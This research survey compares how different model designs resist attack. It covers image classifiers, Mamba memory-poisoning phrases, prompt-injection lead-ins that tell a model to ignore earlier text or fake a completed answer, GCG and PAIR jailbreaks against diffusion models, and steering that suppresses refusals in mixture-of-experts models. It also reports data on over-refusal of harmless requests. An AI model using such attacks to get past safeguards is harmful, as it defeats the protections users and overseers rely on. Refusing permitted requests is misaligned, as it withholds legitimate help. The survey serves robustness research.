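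In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes. They disguised both sets by replacing letters with lookalike characters, then put the disguised text in a template that told the model the text was encoded and asked the model to work with it. The table shows how often each model refused.

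| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused disguised harmless requests just as often as disguised harmful ones, so its refusals in this format don't show whether it recognised harm. Qwen's refusals still depended heavily on the content. A ranking based only on disguised harmful requests would miss this difference, because all four models look almost equally safe on them, with Llama slightly ahead. It would also put Mistral level with Qwen, even though Mistral refused only 38% of harmful requests in plain text.

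Zhang and colleagues then put ordinary, undisguised text in the template. Llama still refused 83% of the harmless requests, so it was reacting mostly to the template. Qwen refused only 12%, which suggests that the unusual characters caused most of its extra refusals.

Benchmarks need to check separately whether a model refuses a request and whether it can understand it. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each model could decode the disguised text. All four could usually read the lookalike characters, so Llama was refusing text it could understand. Mistral refused every request written in bold mathematical letters, harmful or harmless, but it couldn't decode any of them. A benchmark that sent only harmful requests would have given it a perfect score. Maple and colleagues suspect that incomprehension may also explain why encoding attacks did poorly in their benchmark. If so, a more capable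 model could do worse on these attacks because it understands them.

Refusing a suspicious format can be reasonable. Few people send innocent questions in lookalike characters, and Maple and colleagues think that refusing known jailbreak formats may have little downside for users. But refusing formats protects more narrowly than recognising harmful content, since an attacker may find a format that the system doesn't refuse.

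Refusing harmless requests is a clearer drawback. XSTest measures this with harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one defence cut the average attack success rate against Llama 2 7B from 14.2% to 2.2%, but also cut the share of XSTest prompts the model answered from 72% to 30%. Compliance with ordinary instructions fell only from 99.3% to 96.6%, so a standard check of usefulness would have missed most of the added refusals.

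*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found the same pattern with two other defences. The defences caused refusals on fewer than 1% of science, maths and coding questions, but raised refusals on XSTest from about 12% to 21% with one and 28% with the other. For agents, the corresponding check is utility, the share of legitimate tasks they still complete with defences on.

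## Are transformers more robust than convolutional networks at image recognition?

An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, so tests of classifiers avoid most of the judging problems that complicate research on chatbots. Researchers can also train many image networks on the same pictures, which few could afford to do with large language models. Image recognition is therefore the best place to look for an effect of architecture alone. Since 2021, researchers have disputed whether vision transformers resist attack better than convolutional networks.

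### The bounded-perturbation test

In the standard test, the attacker may change every pixel slightly. Colour values in a digital picture usually run from 0 to 255, and the usual limit for photographs is $\varepsilon=4/255$, so no value may move by more than four steps. Robust accuracy over $n$ pictures is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

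The term in brackets equals 1 if the model still labels picture $x_i$ correctly after the change $\delta$, and 0 if it doesn't. Because of the minimum, a picture counts only if the model labels it correctly after every permitted change.

This is the $\ell_\infty$ test, which limits the largest change to any single colour value. An $\ell_2$ test limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an $\ell_1$ test limits the sum of the sizes of the changes. An $\ell_1$ attacker can therefore alter a few pixels drastically. Under one common limit, the attacker could switch 75 of a picture's roughly 150,000 colour values from fully off to fully on.

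Networks with ordinary training fail the $\ell_\infty$ test at 4/255 almost completely, whatever their architecture. To do better they need adversarial training, which adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on attacked pictures:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

Computing the maximum means finding the strongest attack. Doing this exactly would take far too long, so the training program runs a short attack, often between one and ten steps, on each batch of pictures.

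### How weak attacks made networks look robust

A model's measured robust accuracy can fall sharply when an attack gets better at finding harmful changes to the image. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Its robust accuracy was 38.7% against five steps of projected gradient descent, 32.3% against 100 steps, and 26.4% against a stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack.

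Some defences make the gradient, the calculation that guides projected gradient descent, vanish or point the wrong way. This is called gradient masking, and running the attack for more steps doesn't overcome it. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of defensive distillation, a training method that obscures the gradient. The harmful changes still exist, but this kind of attack can't find them.

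Training against one attack can also produce false robustness. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a small state-space model on handwritten digits against projected gradient descent (PGD). The model then classified 99.9% of digits correctly under ten-step PGD, but fewer than 1% under AutoAttack and only 53% when the digits were unaltered. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so testers should be suspicious of a model that scores higher under attack than without it. Qi and colleagues think the training had fitted the model to PGD.

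AutoAttack reduces these problems by running four attacks and counting a picture as robust only if all of them fail. Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size. A third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The last, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the model's outputs, so masking the gradient doesn't stop it. AutoAttack also needs no tuning, so the tester can't weaken it with bad settings. Because the set of attacks is fixed, an unusual defence may still need an adaptive attack. AutoAttack is a reasonable standard for networks with no added defence, which are what most architecture studies compare.

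### The early claims and the first matched test

Early comparisons favoured transformers. Shao and colleagues suggested that convolutions might make a network more vulnerable to attack. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that transformers with enough pre-training coped better with corrupted and unusual pictures. Bai and colleagues objected that these studies had compared a ResNet-50 of about 25 million weights with a transformer of about 86 million. The networks also differed in training data, training length and data augmentation (random alterations to the training pictures).

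A fairer test compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights. Both were trained for 100 passes through ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With ordinary training, both were right on about 77% of clean pictures. Under AutoAttack, DeiT-S led by 22.1% to 17.8% when each pixel could change by at most about a quarter of one brightness step, but both scored zero when the limit was four steps (4/255).

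After adversarial training, ResNet-50 was as robust as the transformer DeiT-S when both used the same activation function, the simple operation that a network applies to the numbers passing between its layers. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, and its robust accuracy was 26.4%, against 35.5% for DeiT-S. When Bai and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU, the smooth alternative that DeiT-S uses, ResNet-50 also scored 35.5%.

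Attention was not needed to close the gap, but architecture may still matter, because an activation function is arguably part of it.

Differences in training explained a similar gap in robustness to visible patches, which covered up to a tenth of the image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S correctly classified 47.7% of patched images and ResNet-50 19.7%. But DeiT-S's training used heavy data augmentation, including CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. ResNet-50 reached 49.1% with CutMix alone, and 52.4% with a second kind of augmentation added.

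### What counts as matched training?

Giving every network the same training can put some at a disadvantage. When Bai and colleagues trained the transformer DeiT-S with a typical convolutional recipe, its accuracy against a 100-step attack fell from 40.3% to 31.9%. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's usual optimiser (the rule for updating weights). Researchers can instead give each network training that suits it, but then the result depends on how hard they looked for good settings.

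Tang and colleagues compared 49 existing architectures and more than 1,200 generated by a search program, using nine kinds of attack at three strengths. Their "aligned" training used the same number of passes through the data and the same data augmentation for every network, but it used one optimiser for convolutional networks and another for transformers, because transformers failed to train with the first. Among networks of comparable size, they found that transformers were more robust to attack, while convolutional networks were more robust to ordinary image problems such as blur.

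Most of these networks had no adversarial training, so the ranking mainly reflects robustness to very small changes in the picture. ViT-B/16, a standard transformer, classified 22% of pictures correctly under the worst of the attacks at the lowest strength, and fewer than 0.1% at the middle strength. The order also changed with attack strength. Under the same attack, DeiT scored higher than the convolutional ResNeXt when changes were limited to half a brightness step, but lower when the limit was two steps. Results also varied widely among convolutional networks, with two of nearly equal size and clean accuracy scoring 36.6% and 23.7% against one attack.

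Tang and colleagues also found that attacks usually transferred better between similar networks. Reusing attacks developed on a convolutional network could therefore flatter transformers.

### Attacks that the networks had not trained on

A real attacker can use a different kind of change from the one a network was trained against. In 2023, Liu, Tang and colleagues trained 20 architectures against $\ell_\infty$ changes and tested them with $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ changes as well (*Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*). Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories.

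Convolutional networks did better against the kind of attack used in training, with a ResNet scoring 45.4% under $\ell_\infty$ AutoAttack and a standard vision transformer 38.0%. When a network had to classify a picture correctly under every attack, the transformer led by 29.2% to 14.3%. The best and worst networks on this combined test were both transformers, PVTv2 at 33.5% and CvT at 8.8%. The networks ranged from under 1 million to 56 million weights, but when Liu and colleagues compared three pairs of similar size, the convolutional network did worse in each.

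Much of this difference may come from patch size rather than attention. PVTv2 normally cuts a CIFAR-10 picture into patches four pixels wide. With single-pixel patches, its $\ell_\infty$ score rose from 38.2% to 46.6%, while its combined score fell from 33.5% to 21.1%. This change alone made the transformer behave much like a convolutional network. The gap also depended on the data. On the combined test, the transformer led ResNet by 15 points on CIFAR-10 but by less than five on ImageNet.

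ResNet is also an old design. Singh, Croce and Hein compared a vision transformer, ViT, with a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023). They varied the training and the stem, the first few layers that turn pixels into the network's internal representation. Both networks normally use a patch stem, which cuts the picture into separate squares. Singh and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional stem, which shrinks the picture gradually using small overlapping filters.

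They also improved the training in three stages. They started from a network that could already classify clean pictures, added heavy augmentation, and extended adversarial training from 50 to 300 passes through the data. The table gives robust accuracy for the small networks, which were all trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes only.

| Network | $\ell_\infty$, basic training | $\ell_\infty$, full training | $\ell_2$, full training | $\ell_1$, full training |
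|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

Better training added about 12 points to every network's $\ell_\infty$ score. With the new stem and full training, ConvNeXt led by only 1.4 points on $\ell_\infty$, and ViT led by about two points on both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$. Among the large versions, ConvNeXt was still slightly ahead on $\ell_\infty$ (56.1% to 54.7%), but ViT was well ahead on $\ell_2$ (56.3% to 49.1%) and $\ell_1$ (32.1% to 23.3%). Singh and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner.

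Their full set of small-network results covers three families, two stems and four stages of training, which is enough to estimate how much each factor mattered. In a standard analysis of variance on the 24 $\ell_\infty$ scores, training accounts for about 76% of the variation, the family for 12% and the stem for 6%. For $\ell_2$, the stem accounts for about 55%, training for 29% and the family for only 1%. These shares depend on the options tested. The basic training was deliberately plain, and comparing only good training methods would give architecture a larger share.

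Results from different papers are even harder to compare. Singh and colleagues list four adversarially trained versions of ViT-S, three of them from earlier work, with $\ell_\infty$ scores from 36.6% to 44.0%. That range is wider than most gaps between families in their own experiments.

### Pre-training, data and size

Many companies adapt an existing network instead of training one from scratch. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers this case with 40 pre-trained networks, two methods of adversarial training, three ways of fine-tuning and six small datasets, or 1,440 combinations. It reports accuracy on clean pictures, on pictures with ordinary corruptions, and under AutoAttack with each of the three kinds of limit.

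After full fine-tuning, a convolutional network came first on each of the six datasets. A large ConvNeXt did best overall, averaging about 66% accuracy across all datasets and tests. Two hybrids of convolution and attention followed at just under 63%. Among the smallest networks, hybrids did best.

This study is good evidence against assuming that transformers are more robust, but it doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Two of the five tests involve no attacker. The researchers also gave each network a computing budget rather than an equal number of trials, so networks that needed less compute to train could have been given more trials to find good settings. Their analysis tests whether groups of networks differ significantly, but it doesn't measure how much of the variation architecture explains.

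The training method also affected the families differently. Convolutional and hybrid networks gained most from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network for giving different predictions on the clean and attacked versions of a picture. Attention-based networks did about equally well with either method. The best average rose from about 41% after five passes through the data during fine-tuning to 66% after 50. The top three networks after five passes had all had adversarial pre-training, but after 50 passes the best such network ranked ninth.

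The method used to train a network on unlabelled pictures can reverse which architecture is more robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) tested seven self-supervised models, which had learned without labels, and one conventional model, none of them adversarially trained. With the MoCoV3 method, attacks cut the accuracy of a ResNet by 46% and that of a similar-sized transformer by 61%. With DINO, they cut the ResNet's accuracy by 55% and the transformer's by 42%, but that transformer had about four times as many weights as the ResNet.

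Self-supervised models were generally more robust than the conventional model at classifying images, but this advantage mostly disappeared in segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. On one dataset, all eight models lost between 73% and 78% of their score. A network's robustness in classification may therefore be a poor guide to its robustness in another task.

More training data seems to improve robustness only slightly once model size is taken into account. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in data, but models with more data also tended to be larger. After accounting for size, the difference was only 0.5 points, while a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rate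 12.5 points lower.

These figures don't carry over to the bounded test, because Zimmerli and colleagues used visible changes such as coloured masks, altered colours and artistic styles. They did not limit the size of these changes or use gradient-based attacks. Larger models also differ from smaller ones in design and training, so model size may not explain all of the difference in robustness.

### State-space networks and added attention

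State-space networks for images are newer and less studied. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) reports that one of them, VMamba, resisted attacks better than transformers did, but that making it larger helped relatively little.

Qi and colleagues studied how adversarial training affects such networks. They fed CIFAR-10 pictures, pixel by pixel, to five small models. S4 updates its running summary by fixed rules, Mamba adjusts the rules to the input, and Mega combines a simple state-space component with attention. The table gives robust accuracy for these three after training with projected gradient descent (PGD) or TRADES.

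| Model | PGD training, ten-step attack | PGD training, AutoAttack | TRADES, ten-step attack | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 36.2% | 30.9% | 36.0% | 30.6% |
| Mamba | 36.0% | 33.1% | 34.8% | 29.9% |
| Mega (with attention) | 40.5% | 25.8% | 43.7% | 37.5% |

Qi and colleagues concluded that attention markedly improved the balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy. It did under the ten-step attack, but under AutoAttack, Mega was the best of the five models after TRADES and the worst after PGD training. On handwritten digits, Mega was the worst even after TRADES, scoring 11% against AutoAttack while S4 scored 89%. Both models scored about 99% against the ten-step attack, so the ten-step attack alone would not have revealed this gap.

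Mega also overfitted. During PGD training on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under the ten-step attack peaked at 40.5% but fell to 30.7% by the end. Qi and colleagues argue that attention helps by rescaling the errors that an attack causes inside the network. Adding a simple scaling step to models without attention brought most of the same benefit without the overfitting. If they are right, a state-space network may not need attention to benefit from adversarial training.

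### Which findings survive matched training?

The most direct way to measure the effect of attention is to replace it with convolution and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Singh and colleagues' third family nearly does this, using a transformer's layout with convolutions instead of attention. With the patch stem and full training, it scored 44.2% on $\ell_\infty$ and the transformer scored 44.0%. With the convolutional stem, it scored 45.9% and the transformer scored 48.1%. Liu and colleagues made similar replacements in a hybrid network, CoAtNet. The version with the most attention scored 30.3% on their combined test and the version with none scored 27.6%, but a version with a little attention scored lowest, at 26.7%.

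Attention may therefore help slightly, but these effects are much smaller than the gaps that started the dispute. When training is matched, neither transformers nor convolutional networks are generally more robust. There is better evidence that some smaller design choices improve robustness. The convolutional stem made the fully trained version of all three families more robust to all three kinds of attack. Smooth activation functions helped in Bai and colleagues' experiment and, according to Singh and colleagues, in earlier work on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

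In some experiments, transformers resist unfamiliar attacks better than convolutional networks do, but how much better depends on the dataset, patch size, stem and network size. Larger networks are usually more robust than smaller ones of the same family, though Tang and colleagues found exceptions among lightweight designs.

The strongest published models don't all belong to one family either. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. A transformer led on ImageNet, with a robust accuracy of 62.1%, and a convolutional network led on CIFAR-10's $\ell_\infty$ test, with 75.3%. The newest models in the ranking date from 2024.

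Bunzel mainly compared the accuracy of adversarially trained models on clean images with that of the same architectures trained without adversarial examples, a comparison that robustness papers usually leave out. The robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of tiny images. About half of the matches across all the datasets used a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14 points. For someone building an image classifier, whether to use adversarial training at all may therefore matter more than the choice between a good transformer and a good convolutional network.

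## Do language models built differently from the standard transformer resist attack better?

Few researchers can afford to train matched sets of large language models, so comparisons of language architectures mostly use existing models, which differ in data, size and safety training. Most published jailbreaks also target transformers that generate text from left to right. It is therefore easy to mistake the effects of these differences, or of the choice of attack, for an effect of architecture.

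### How a short phrase can erase a state-space model's memory

At each token $x_t$, a state-space model updates its running summary $h$:

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t$$

Here $A_t$ sets how much of the old summary is kept, and $B_t$ sets how much of the new token is added. In Mamba, the best-known state-space language model, both depend on the new token. This lets the model skip filler and retain a name or a date, but it also gives whoever writes the input some control over what the model forgets.

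If each of six successive tokens keeps only 30% of the existing summary, less than a thousandth of the original ($0.3^6$) remains. In general, $L$ tokens that each keep at most a fraction $\rho$ leave at most $\rho^L$ of the old summary, and their own contributions replace the rest.

A transformer has no such bottleneck because it stores a separate record for every earlier token in its context window, and attention can use any of them. A distracting phrase may draw attention away from a passage, but the passage's records remain available for later questions about it.

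Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, searched for six-token strings that would overwrite Mamba's summary. With the best string, the first layer's summary was almost the same whether or not the model had read a passage beforehand (a similarity of 0.997, where 1 means the two summaries point in exactly the same direction). These strings were gibberish, but ordinary phrases can also do damage.

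To measure the damage, Le Mercier and colleagues built a test from the abstracts of 120 research papers. The model reads one abstract, then a disruptive phrase, then six other abstracts, and finally answers two true-or-false questions about the first. Their skill score subtracts what guessing would achieve:

$$\text{skill}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{accuracy}-0.5}{0.5}\right)$$

The table gives the results for seven phrases that need no access to the model's weights. Pythia is a transformer of the same size as Mamba and was trained on the same data. SmolLM3 is a newer transformer, and Jamba is a much larger hybrid whose layers are seven-eighths Mamba and one-eighth attention.

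| Model | Skill without a phrase | Average with a phrase | Lowest with a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |

Mamba lost 62% of its skill on average, while Pythia lost none. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that the weakness is architectural.

### Does the matched transformer settle it?

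Mamba lost 62% of its lead over chance, but that lead was small. Its accuracy fell from about 62% to 55% on questions where random guessing would get 50%. The fall is probably real, because Mamba was clearly better than chance before the attack, and five of the seven phrases each lowered its accuracy by 5 to 8 points, more than luck would plausibly explain.

Pythia answered about 52% of the questions correctly with no attack. Because of this floor effect, its score couldn't fall further, and Pythia would have looked immune to these phrases whether it was or not. The matched pair is decent evidence that Mamba is vulnerable, but very poor evidence that a transformer with the same training isn't.

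Le Mercier and colleagues saw this problem and added SmolLM3, which answered everything correctly, even under attack. But SmolLM3 was trained on different data from Mamba and Pythia and, unlike them, had also been trained to follow instructions. Jamba, which also had instruction training, did just as well with mostly Mamba layers. SmolLM3's resistance could therefore come from its training rather than from attention. The natural control would be a Mamba model of similar size with instruction training, but Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no open one and rest their claim on the mechanism instead.

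The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. In its favour, a phrase in the same format but with harmless content lowered Mamba's accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for a version about deleting information, so Mamba was not simply following an instruction to forget. But overwriting the first layer's summary is evidently not enough, because most of the strings that an optimiser found for doing so damaged Mamba's answers less than the ordinary phrases did. Activity in the middle of the network predicted the damage much better, with a correlation of −0.97 at one layer.

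Adding a one-sentence reminder to the wrapper also cut Mamba's average loss of skill under attack from 62% to about 40%. The reminder, placed just before the question, told Mamba to focus on the first abstract. It raised average skill under attack from 0.091 to 0.165, but skill without an attack only from 0.242 to 0.275. A reminder cannot restore information that the model has lost, so some of the damage was probably a failure to use information it still had.

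The punctuation in one of the seven phrases changed the length of the decoded text by one character, so a simple scoring program would have cut the first letter off every answer. It would have read all 960 of Mamba's replies as "rue" or "alse" and scored its accuracy as zero. When the answers were read correctly, Mamba's accuracy was 59.7%, only slightly below the 61.5% it scored without an attack. The same truncation affected the transformers, so memory did not cause it.

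### Do hybrids inherit the weakness?

Jamba matters more to a buyer than Mamba because it is a finished commercial model. It resisted all seven phrases, as one might expect if its attention layers recover what the Mamba layers lose. But an optimised string reduced its skill to zero, while SmolLM3 and two instruction-trained Llama transformers, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, resisted the same string.

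This result may not show a state-space weakness, because the string contained a special token, a reserved marker for the end of a text, which can disrupt a model without touching its running summary. The same string may also be ordinary text in another model's vocabulary, in which case the models did not face the same attack. Pythia's skill also fell to zero, although from only 0.033. Le Mercier and colleagues accept that the result probably had mixed causes and don't count it as clean evidence against state-space models.

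Their better evidence comes from prompt injection tests on tasks such as spam detection. They measured how often an injected instruction succeeded alone and with various lead-ins, some of which resemble the phrases that had worsened Mamba's performance.

| Model | Instruction alone | With an order to ignore earlier text | With a fake completed answer | With all lead-ins combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
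| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 49% | 61% | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 50% | 38% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 14% | 40% | 17% |

The combined lead-in raised the attack success rate against Jamba by half and lowered it against the larger Llama. Le Mercier and colleagues interpret this as a sign that damage to Jamba's memory makes injection easier. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because a fake completed answer (third column) raised the rate against both models by 46% in relative terms. The larger Llama resisted the combined attack better because the order to ignore earlier text made the attack less effective against it, as the researchers acknowledge. The two Llamas, both transformers, also reacted in opposite ways to two of the lead-ins. Jamba was the easiest of the three to attack, but differences in training could explain that just as well as its Mamba layers could.

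Mamba-2, the successor design, has a simpler forgetting rule. One number controls a whole section of the summary, so a single bad value wipes that section, but an attacker has to wipe many sections at once. The seven phrases had mixed effects on Mamba-2. A targeted search found other phrases that reduced its score to zero, but this was a small drop because it scored only 0.117 without an attack. Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid that uses Mamba-2 layers, scored 0.892 without an attack. Six of the seven phrases slightly raised its score, and one cut it to 0.683.

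The weakness may be easier to detect than to remove if the mid-network signal is as reliable as it looks. Le Mercier and colleagues report that a detector they built using this signal scored 99.3% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, and 91.6% on phrases with an unfamiliar structure. They tested it only on job application screening.

### How a diffusion language model might correct itself

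At each step, a typical diffusion language model predicts a token for every blank in its answer, using the words on both sides. It keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and leaves the other positions blank. The prompt stays fixed throughout.

Many jailbreaks work by getting a left-to-right model to begin its answer agreeably, since a model that has written "Sure" tends to keep complying. A diffusion model might resist these attacks better, because it may still revise an agreeable opening. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in a model called LLaDA-1.5, where agreeable fragments appeared in early steps and often gave way to a refusal later.

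They turned the observation into a small theory. Let $D_t$ be the probability that the answer is unsafe when $t$ steps remain, and assume that each step shrinks it by a factor $\alpha_t$ below 1. If an attack can push the probability no higher than $\delta$, then at the end

$$D_0\le\delta\prod_{t}\alpha_t$$

If each of 32 steps multiplied the attack's effect by 0.9, only about 3% of the effect would be left. This figure depends on whether the steps actually shrink the effect.

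To test this, He and colleagues sampled provisional answers at each step and counted how many contained a stock refusal phrase. The share without one fell steadily as generation went on. This fits the theory, but it would also happen if the early answers were too jumbled to contain a complete phrase. A model that always refused in the end would then show the same curve even if it had never been likely to comply.

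Two later studies suggest that self-correction is less special than it seemed. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found signs of refusal among the candidate words in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 100% of its safe ones. In the unsafe answers, these signs were weaker and faded as other continuations replaced them. Repeated guessing can therefore gradually remove a refusal as well as an agreeable opening.

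In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the ratio of the probability of refusal words to that of compliant words before the model commits its first word. This ratio was 5 to 11 times higher for harmful queries than for harmless ones. At least for plain requests, much of safety training's effect seems to occur before the model could begin correcting its output.

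### When the attack suits only one architecture

He and colleagues' main comparison uses GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a request. GCG succeeded against LLaDA-1.5 on 16% of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They cite a success rate of about 50% against Llama 3 8B, a transformer of similar size.

The 50% comes from another team's study, and the two models differ in training data and safety training as well as in how they generate text. He et al. also had LLaDA-1.5 fill its blanks strictly from left to right, to make it more like the models GCG was designed for. That was reasonable, but it means the 16% wasn't measured with the model running as people normally use it. The attack may also have added little, since plain requests from the same benchmark succeeded 10% of the time in their other tests.

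The measured success rate here also depends on the judge. AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that develops its own strategies, had a success rate of 66% against the original LLaDA when scored by a keyword rule, but 12% when scored by a model judge.

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) make a closer comparison in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*. They paired two diffusion models with transformers of similar size, LLaDA with Llama 3 and Dream with Qwen2.5, and adapted GCG to diffusion. Their version searched for short strings that made a model answer trivia questions wrongly. The best strings cut accuracy by 0.44 for Llama 3 and 0.25 for Qwen2.5, but by only 0.05 for Dream. LLaDA's accuracy rose slightly.

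This comparison also has a floor effect, because the diffusion models had much less accuracy to lose. On clean trivia questions, LLaDA was right 18.5% of the time and Dream 22%, compared with 54.5% for Llama 3 and 40% for Qwen.

The search may also have been too weak. GCG follows the gradient, and a diffusion model's gradient depends on which words are blank. Yadav and colleagues sampled one random pattern of blanks at each step, so the gradients were large but inconsistent, and the search kept changing direction without making progress. This resembles the gradient masking that made some image networks look robust. Averaging over many patterns might give a steadier direction but would take more computation. The researchers claim resistance only to short GCG strings found in 50 steps.

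Yadav and colleagues also tested ordinary noise, such as typing errors and missing words, and the results differed between the two pairs. LLaDA held up better than Llama 3 in about nine out of ten conditions, but Dream did no better than Qwen on two sets of questions and significantly worse on the third. If generating text by diffusion protected a model from noise, both diffusion models should have done better, so the researchers attribute the difference to each model's particular training.

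Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* that attacks suited to diffusion models remove much of these models' apparent advantage. The table shows how often four diffusion models produced harmful answers to HarmBench requests. GCG and PAIR were both developed in work on left-to-right models. PAIR uses one language model to repeatedly rewrite a request to get it past another.

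| Model | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | Attack suited to diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 18% | 24% | 44% | 76% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 17% | 28% | 41% | 77% |
| Dream | 0% | 7% | 2% | 77% |
| MMaDA | 29% | 39% | 40% | 61% |

Dream is by far the hardest model to break in the first three columns. In the last column it is level with the two LLaDA models, and MMaDA, which had looked like one of the weakest, is the hardest to break. The results of the older attacks mostly reflected how well each attack happened to fit each model. Some of Dream's lead in the first three columns may also reflect general caution. According to *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Dream refused 33% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, the most of the three diffusion models tested.

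An attack built for one architecture tends to make others look more robust than they are. The phrases that Le Mercier and colleagues used exploit the way a state-space model forgets, so a transformer's resistance to them is little evidence that it would resist attacks built for transformers. GCG likewise overstates the robustness of diffusion models. Bach and colleagues note that attacks such as GCG need new work before they carry over to diffusion. Until someone has done that work, a low success rate on a new architecture may only mean that few people have tried to attack it.

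Comparing a diffusion model and a left-to-right model with the same training would help isolate the effect of architecture. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained such a pair on a small scale, using the same 50 million tokens of simple stories and the same number of training steps. The left-to-right model wrote more fluent stories, while the diffusion model's were more varied. Vicentino did not attack either model, and models trained only on stories have no safety training to break.

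### Where a mixture of experts keeps its refusals

In a mixture of experts, the selector, usually called a router, gives each expert a score for the current token and turns the scores into weights $p_e$ that add up to 1. Only the $k$ experts with the highest weights run, and the layer adds their outputs together:

$$y=\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top }k}p_e\,F_e(x)$$

Here $F_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$ for token $x$. Mixtral, an open model from 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token. OLMoE uses eight of 64, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of 128.

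A mixture-of-experts model may have a weakness that a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, doesn't. If only a few experts have learned to refuse, the model might not refuse an input whose tokens go to other experts.

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) measured how concentrated refusal is, using a white-box method that suppresses refusals by shifting a model's internal values. Applied to whole layers of OLMoE, Mixtral and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the method made the models comply with 65% to 95% of harmful requests. A shift calculated from a single expert achieved 78% of that effect on average when the researchers could pick the best place to apply it, and 54% when they had to use the same place as the whole-layer shift. One expert can therefore carry much of the refusal signal, but usually not all of it.

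Shifts limited to the full method's location had about 76% of that method's effect with no system prompt, but only 46% when the prompt included safety instructions. Apparently, instructions in the system prompt can involve parts of the network beyond the experts.

Models also differ in how concentrated their safety behaviour is. *GateBreaker* (2025) found it strongly concentrated in a small share of GPT-OSS-20B's experts, but found a different pattern in Mixtral. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) found that Mixtral used nearly the same broad range of experts for harmful and harmless prompts. Of its 256 experts across all layers, the busiest 174 handled 80% of the routing for harmful prompts, compared with 176 for harmless ones.

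Switching off five experts cut Mixtral's refusals from 24 to 14 out of 100 harmful prompts. In a second experiment, switching off another five cut them from 34 to 22. But the unmodified model's refusals differed by ten between the two experiments, about as much as switching off the experts changed them. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a university course project whose routing analysis used only ten prompts of each kind.

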